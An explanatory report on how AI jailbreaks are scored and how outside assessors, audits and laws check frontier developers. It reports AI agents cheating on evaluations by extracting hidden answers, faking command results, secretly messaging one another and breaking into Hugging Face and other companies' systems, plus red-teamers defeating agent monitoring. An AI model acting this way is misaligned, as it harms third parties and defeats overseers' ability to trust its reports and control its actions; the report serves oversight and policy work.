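The companies that drafted the scale also build or sell the models it would apply to. The rule against lowering the final level gives limited protection, because a company that underestimates capability gain starts with a low minimum. Secrecy can also lower the score, because a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero for discoverability. The secrecy does reduce risk, but developers often require it themselves.

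Outside testers already complain about how developers judge their findings. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave describes companies that listen to reports but dispute how severe the flaws are and decide on their own when to update safeguards. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, so he knows the process well and would also benefit from better terms for testers.

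Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies under review will lack credibility, and that it would be better to develop it through an existing body such as OWASP, a software security organisation with its own AI scoring project. The founding members of that project include the Resilient Cyber writer, representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and people from government agencies and universities. Developers would therefore have less influence over the scale at OWASP, but they would still have some.

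The article also draws a lesson from CVSS, the 0-to-10 score that security staff have long used for ordinary software flaws. US federal rules used to set repair deadlines by this score, but now use a method that considers, among other things, whether attackers are exploiting a flaw. The CJS axes similarly leave out where a model is deployed, though the same jailbreak could be a nuisance in a customer service chatbot and a disaster in an agent that controls a company's servers.

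To reduce the conflict of interest without replacing the whole scale, a government institute or another outside body could run the capability gain comparison while the developer scores the rest. Capability gain matters most because a zero there ends the scoring. After the dispute, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and said it would share significant jailbreaks with them. Those testers could make the comparison before a disagreement becomes public. Anthropic also opened a HackerOne programme for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, but it reviews those reports itself.

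The idea has since spread beyond Anthropic's partners. On November 10, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, had proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's four axes. Wider support would make ratings easier to compare, but the developers would still be writing the standard for their own products.

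In the Fable 5 case, more reviewers did find more flaws. At the end of June, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak, consistent with the bounty's result, but Amazon had found a narrower bypass. The reviewers lacked an agreed measure of the bypass's severity and a judge that both sides trusted. The dispute ended with a new classifier and a decision by the government, which had been a party to it, rather than with an independent finding about who was right. One case can't show how often this happens, and this one became public only because the government intervened.

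## What outside assessors of AI companies can see, choose and publish

Most of the outside experts who took sides over Fable 5 had not read the disputed report. Assessors appointed by a developer see much more, but the developer largely decides what they can examine, how long they have and what they may tell the public.

### Who assesses the models, and who pays

Only a few organisations assess the most advanced models before release. Governments run two of them, CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain. Among private organisations, METR studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, SecureBio tests whether models could help people misuse biology, and Apollo Research looks for models that deceive their users or developers.

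OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three ways the company uses outsiders. Some assessors run their own tests on an early version of a model. Others review the methods behind OpenAI's tests, usually when repeating the tests would take equipment that few outsiders have. Specialists such as biologists try the model on problems from their field and rate how much it would help a novice.

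A review of methods can change what a developer does. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, its staff tried to train the model to be as dangerous as possible. Outside assessors, including METR, spent several weeks reviewing these experiments. OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. It gave no example of a danger that the original experiments would have missed, so the value of the changes is hard to judge.

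OpenAI offers to pay every assessor, in money or free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the result. An assessor who wants another contract still has a reason to be lenient, as the auditors in Gujarat did. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from people who work at frontier developers. Its funding comes mainly from other donations. In August 2026, it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months.

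But METR accepts large amounts of free model use, and it needs a developer's permission to examine anything unreleased. If OpenAI ended the relationship, METR would keep its income but lose much of what it studies. Refusing payment therefore removes one cause of capture, but METR's dependence on developers for access is another.

Developers can also decline to take part, which avoids the risk of a bad report. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models since March 2023. METR wrote 12 of them in partnership with the model's developer, either OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. METR has also worked with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, but it can't make any company cooperate.

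### What an assessor may publish

In November 2025 OpenAI released excerpts from its contracts with assessors. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and need OpenAI's written approval to publish their research. The confidential material includes the assessor's own results from unreleased models and the terms of the contract. Another excerpt exempts results from the public version of a model and ends most confidentiality obligations after two years, except those covering trade secrets. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

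METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is an example of how this works. OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a version without the usual safeguards, and the raw chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working out what to do. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, meaning the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts:

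| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR (2026) did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, partly because of other test scores OpenAI had supplied. An outside assessor's conclusion can depend on the developer's evidence even when the assessor has run its own tests.

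OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR said it had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and that it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". There is no sign that OpenAI misused this right, but readers could not easily tell if a developer did.

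SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers the same model's abilities in biology. On three of four knowledge tests, the model scored higher than every model SecureBio had previously tested. The two outside assessors mostly looked for different dangers, so together they covered more than one could have, but if either was careless, the other was unlikely to notice.

Secrecy also limits checking within an assessor. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Their colleagues therefore can't check the results. METR has good reason to be careful, since attackers stole one of its access keys in 2026, though it believes they got no sensitive information.

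### Longer visits

Some of METR's recent work goes beyond testing a model from outside. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Later that year, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed several new weaknesses.

These visits show that outsiders can find flaws that a company's staff had not yet found, but not how many flaws remained or whether the staff would have found the same ones a month later. Contracts and access lists provide even less evidence about the benefit of independence, because they record what an assessor could examine, not what a less independent assessor would have missed. Measuring that benefit would require comparing assessors working under different terms on the same system.

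METR also reviews Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models, and has published five reviews since October 2025. For one, Anthropic supplied the draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The report under review relied heavily on non-public evidence, such as internal tests of how well models do AI research. METR tries to mark each conclusion that draws on such evidence, so readers can see which ones they have to trust METR on.

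Publication delays limit what these reviews can achieve. METR first published its review of that February 2026 report in May, and its reviews of two sections of the August report appeared in October and November. By the time the public can read a review, people may have been using the models for months, though the review can still improve the next report.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym that require an agent to attack a program through a specified weakness. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to leave messages for one another and began looking for ways to cheat.

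Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and the conditions they worked under. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents faked the recorded result of at least one command, always as a small experiment.

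The investigation also changed the accepted explanation of the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, published in July, reported OpenAI's account that the agents had wanted to steal solutions. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, because many already believed their tasks had no legitimate solution. A company trying to prevent a repeat would need to know this, because hiding the answers better would not have removed the motive.

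#### What more time and data added

OpenAI and METR originally planned a two-day visit. OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In its draft reports, METR pointed out the gaps in this evidence, and OpenAI invited the team back twice and provided a much fuller set. The final report draws on about 1,300 transcripts, less than a quarter of which METR had seen after the first visit.

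The extra visits corrected mistakes. For example, the investigators had thought that a term in the agents' messages meant a phase of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent that organised much of the cheating. A report based on the first two days would have been wrong about who was in charge.

METR also checked whether OpenAI's selection had left much out. It picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace each one to an agent in the transcripts, and estimated that those agents accounted for well over 95% of the relevant message activity. Any assessor who depends on a company for data could use the same method. METR's check couldn't rule out deliberate deception, because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

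#### What METR could not examine

According to The Decoder, METR said before the investigation that a full inquiry would need complete transcripts, staff interviews, the training data and the ability to run the models. It got most of the transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. But it could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers, and the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

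OpenAI chose the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover the agents' earlier use of unauthorised message boards, their later breach of OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or its plans for repairs. The report therefore gives useful information about what the agents did but almost none about whether OpenAI had been negligent.

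The investigators also had to rely on AI to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of words or more. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, missed a large amount of data in one case, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. METR could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis. This is an extreme case of a reviewer sharing a blind spot with the system it reviews. A competitor's model might have made different mistakes, but OpenAI would probably have objected to sending it confidential transcripts.

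#### Who had the last word

METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, whereas METR's private report to the company had more than 100. METR paraphrased others, and said that the public report noted any other removal that mattered to METR's conclusions.

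OpenAI also commented on matters other than secrecy, and METR made some changes to emphasis and tone in response. METR acknowledged in a footnote that it worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this worry had influenced some of its judgment calls, but it stood by its substantive claims. Few reviewers describe the pressure on them so openly, and the footnote is good evidence that dependence on access can influence a reviewer who takes no money.

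Critics objected mainly to OpenAI's control over the investigation. One commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. In September, a letter published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted METR's and Redwood's access to any information.

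Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel companies to provide documents and testimony, and can bring in specialists such as METR. Such a body could have asked the questions that METR's agreement excluded, but like any investigator, it would have struggled to read a thousand enormous transcripts.

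### How much an audit can establish

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies, including models used internally, protection against theft, and how managers make safety decisions. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit's result deserves, because audits vary so much in depth.

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Status |
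|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | How a particular system performs, if the company's information is accurate | The best of current practice, recommended for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | How well the company manages its main risks, with less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The same across all relevant systems and processes, with few assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
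| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything significant | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer claims that its staff investigate every warning from its monitoring system. An auditor at the lowest level might accept the developer's summary of the warnings. An auditor at the second level could read some of the original records and interview the staff. An auditor at the highest level could also tell whether the developer had deleted any records before handing over the rest.

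METR's investigation had some features of the second level, such as interviews and access to raw records, but it covered one incident rather than a whole company. Its conclusions also assumed that OpenAI's records were genuine, so six days in the company's offices fell far short of ruling out deception.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit results to expire. Each report would state the conditions under which it holds, and would lapse if the developer changed the model or its safeguards enough that those conditions were no longer met. Customers would then know not to rely on an audit that predates an important new feature. Euler's users may have relied on such an audit.

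#### Safeguards against capture

The proposal includes several safeguards against lenient auditing. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties to the company. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor, and people moving between an auditor and a developer would have to wait before starting the new job. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's, and the company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The company's board would receive the full report even if the public saw only a summary.

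Brundage and colleagues propose a separate non-profit that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. They model it on the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies, and would have the government approve its standards. It would act as the second supervisor in Kofman and Lawarrée's model, provided it re-examined some of the original evidence and didn't just read reports.

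None of their eight recommended next steps takes the choice of auditor away from the company. They call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors, but the Gujarat reform changed who chose the auditors as well as who paid them.

#### The industry's narrower view

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, sees a more limited role for outside assessment. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessment as a complement to a developer's own tests, not a replacement, to be used "where appropriate". Developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply the assessors look. One of the three purposes it lists is to provide extra staff or expertise for the developer's own testing, which is useful but not much of a check on the developer.

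The forum raises three practical objections to going further. The first, cost, is valid. METR used about $400,000 worth of model access in six days, which a large developer can easily afford but many assessors could not. If developers provide the computing power for free, as OpenAI did, assessors become more dependent on them. A common fund that all the developers paid into would avoid this.

Secrecy is a weaker objection. The forum warns that repeating a developer's tests may expose trade secrets or systems the developer can't share safely. But Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show confidential material to financial auditors and potential buyers. They suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive records on site, and METR's work at OpenAI shows that this is practical.

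The shortage of qualified assessors is the hardest problem to overcome. The forum describes an immature field with few organisations that can do rigorous work, and no technical standards that would make their results comparable. Some safeguards against capture would make the shortage worse, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. A long waiting period before they could audit would keep them out when they are most needed. Accrediting more organisations quickly would ease the shortage but might let in auditors who only work through checklists.

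### Researchers whom nobody appointed

People who have no contract with an AI company find many of the flaws in its systems. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a large group of security, law and AI researchers, called for standard flaw reports, wider disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a way to pass reports between companies.

Safe harbour matters because companies' terms of use often forbid the behaviour that testers have to imitate. A tester who repeatedly asks a chatbot for dangerous information looks much like a criminal, and may lose their account or face a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues would protect only testers who follow good practice, so that safe harbour doesn't excuse carelessness.

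A company's promise can't remove every legal risk. A tester who finds that a model produces sexual images of children may commit a crime just by keeping one as proof. Only one of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues examined for FLARE-AI gave guidance on this. Only three allowed anonymous reports, which might protect researchers who don't trust a company's promise.

#### One report for several companies

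In consultations with 49 experts from 32 organisations, Longpre and colleagues heard that many researchers did not know where to report a flaw. Reporting forms ranged from seven fields on OpenAI's security form to 53 on one run by MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attack methods. People who report flaws wanted short forms, while those who receive the reports wanted enough detail to reproduce the flaw.

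FLARE-AI is their attempt to satisfy both. The reporter answers a few questions about the type of flaw, and the form then shows only the fields that apply. Six of the 17 to 30 fields are required. The reporter can download the result or send it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. Developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took part in the design.

Sending one report to several companies would be most useful for a jailbreak that works on many companies' models, since one researcher could alert them all in an afternoon. It might also add to the volume of reports that led Google to suspend part of its bounty, because a worthless report sent to five companies has to be checked five times. Standard fields could help companies reject such reports faster, but nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to quicker repairs.

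#### What hunters say they want

Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, asked bounty hunters what attracts and deters them. The researchers had 56 hunters list everything that influenced them, and merged similar answers into 54 factors. Another 159 hunters then rated each factor, and the researchers interviewed 24 people to learn the reasons.

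They compared ratings instead of averaging them, because the step from "moderately" to "very" important may not equal the step from "very" to "extremely". They gave each factor a worth, *π*, and the chance that a hunter ranks factor *j* above factor *k* is *π*ⱼ / (*π*ⱼ + *π*ₖ). If money has three times the worth of another factor, hunters rank money higher 75% of the time.

The benefits bug hunters valued most were money and the chance to learn. When they chose between programmes, scope mattered most, because a wider scope gives them a better chance of finding something. The worst problems were slow replies and disputes over how serious a flaw was. Legal protection also mattered to them. AI developers that exclude most kinds of flaw, or that settle disputes by themselves, may therefore put off skilled people whatever reward they offer.

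Reputation ranked near the bottom, which is surprising because many of HackerOne's most published hunters link their profiles to personal or professional pages. Hunters may value a job more than the reputation that helps them get it, or may be reluctant to admit they want recognition. If the ranking is right, the secrecy rules in jailbreak bounties may deter fewer people than critics think, though secrecy also makes it harder to learn from other people's work.

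The survey may understate what deters people from hunting for bugs. Most of the 159 respondents probably came from a group of 586 hunters whom the researchers contacted because they had a public report in the first half of 2020, so people who had given up, or who never dared to start for fear of being sued, are likely to be missing. The answers also predate bounties on AI models, and a biology expert testing a chatbot may want something quite different from what a hunter of website flaws wants.

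### What the law requires

No law in force in late 2026 requires an AI developer to undergo two independent reviews of the same system or to accept a reviewer assigned by someone else.

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside review. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent outside evaluators of their choosing test a model before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody qualified. The second exception is understandable because there are so few assessors, but it also gives developers a reason not to search very hard.

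The code has stronger rules for models already on the market. Signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access, and must not retaliate against them for testing or publishing in good faith. Signatories normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's jailbreak bounty combines a safe harbour with a limit on publication delays.

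California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of outside assessors. When they release a new model, they must also state how far such assessors were involved. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that it had used none. New York's RAISE Act was signed in December 2025 and takes effect in January 2027. Its amended version closely follows California's law. An early draft required a yearly independent audit, but legislators removed that requirement.

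#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in Congress, would go much further by licensing Independent Verification Organizations, private bodies that check whether a developer's safety measures keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. According to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article supporting the plan, verification would be compulsory for the most powerful models. The verifiers would report to CAISI at least twice a year. If one found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it.

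In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that the public now learns about dangerous failures only when companies choose to reveal them. Their best example is Anthropic's disclosure in July that its models had hacked three other companies some months earlier. A contractor had mistakenly given a test system internet access, and nobody noticed the break-ins at the time. Their other example, the attack on Hugging Face, is weaker because Hugging Face's own security team detected it. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes this kind of verification, so he has an interest in the bill's success.

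Freedman and Hadfield present the bill as a way to create a market for verification, but they do not say who would choose a developer's verifier. If developers choose their own, verifiers will compete for their business, much as rating agencies do, and a licence would only prevent the worst results. The government could reduce the danger by assigning verifiers, or by having a second verifier recheck some of the first one's work.

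In July, six House members from both parties proposed a bill that would require security audits by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* (2026). Congress appeared unlikely to pass any AI safety law before the November election, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms*. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.
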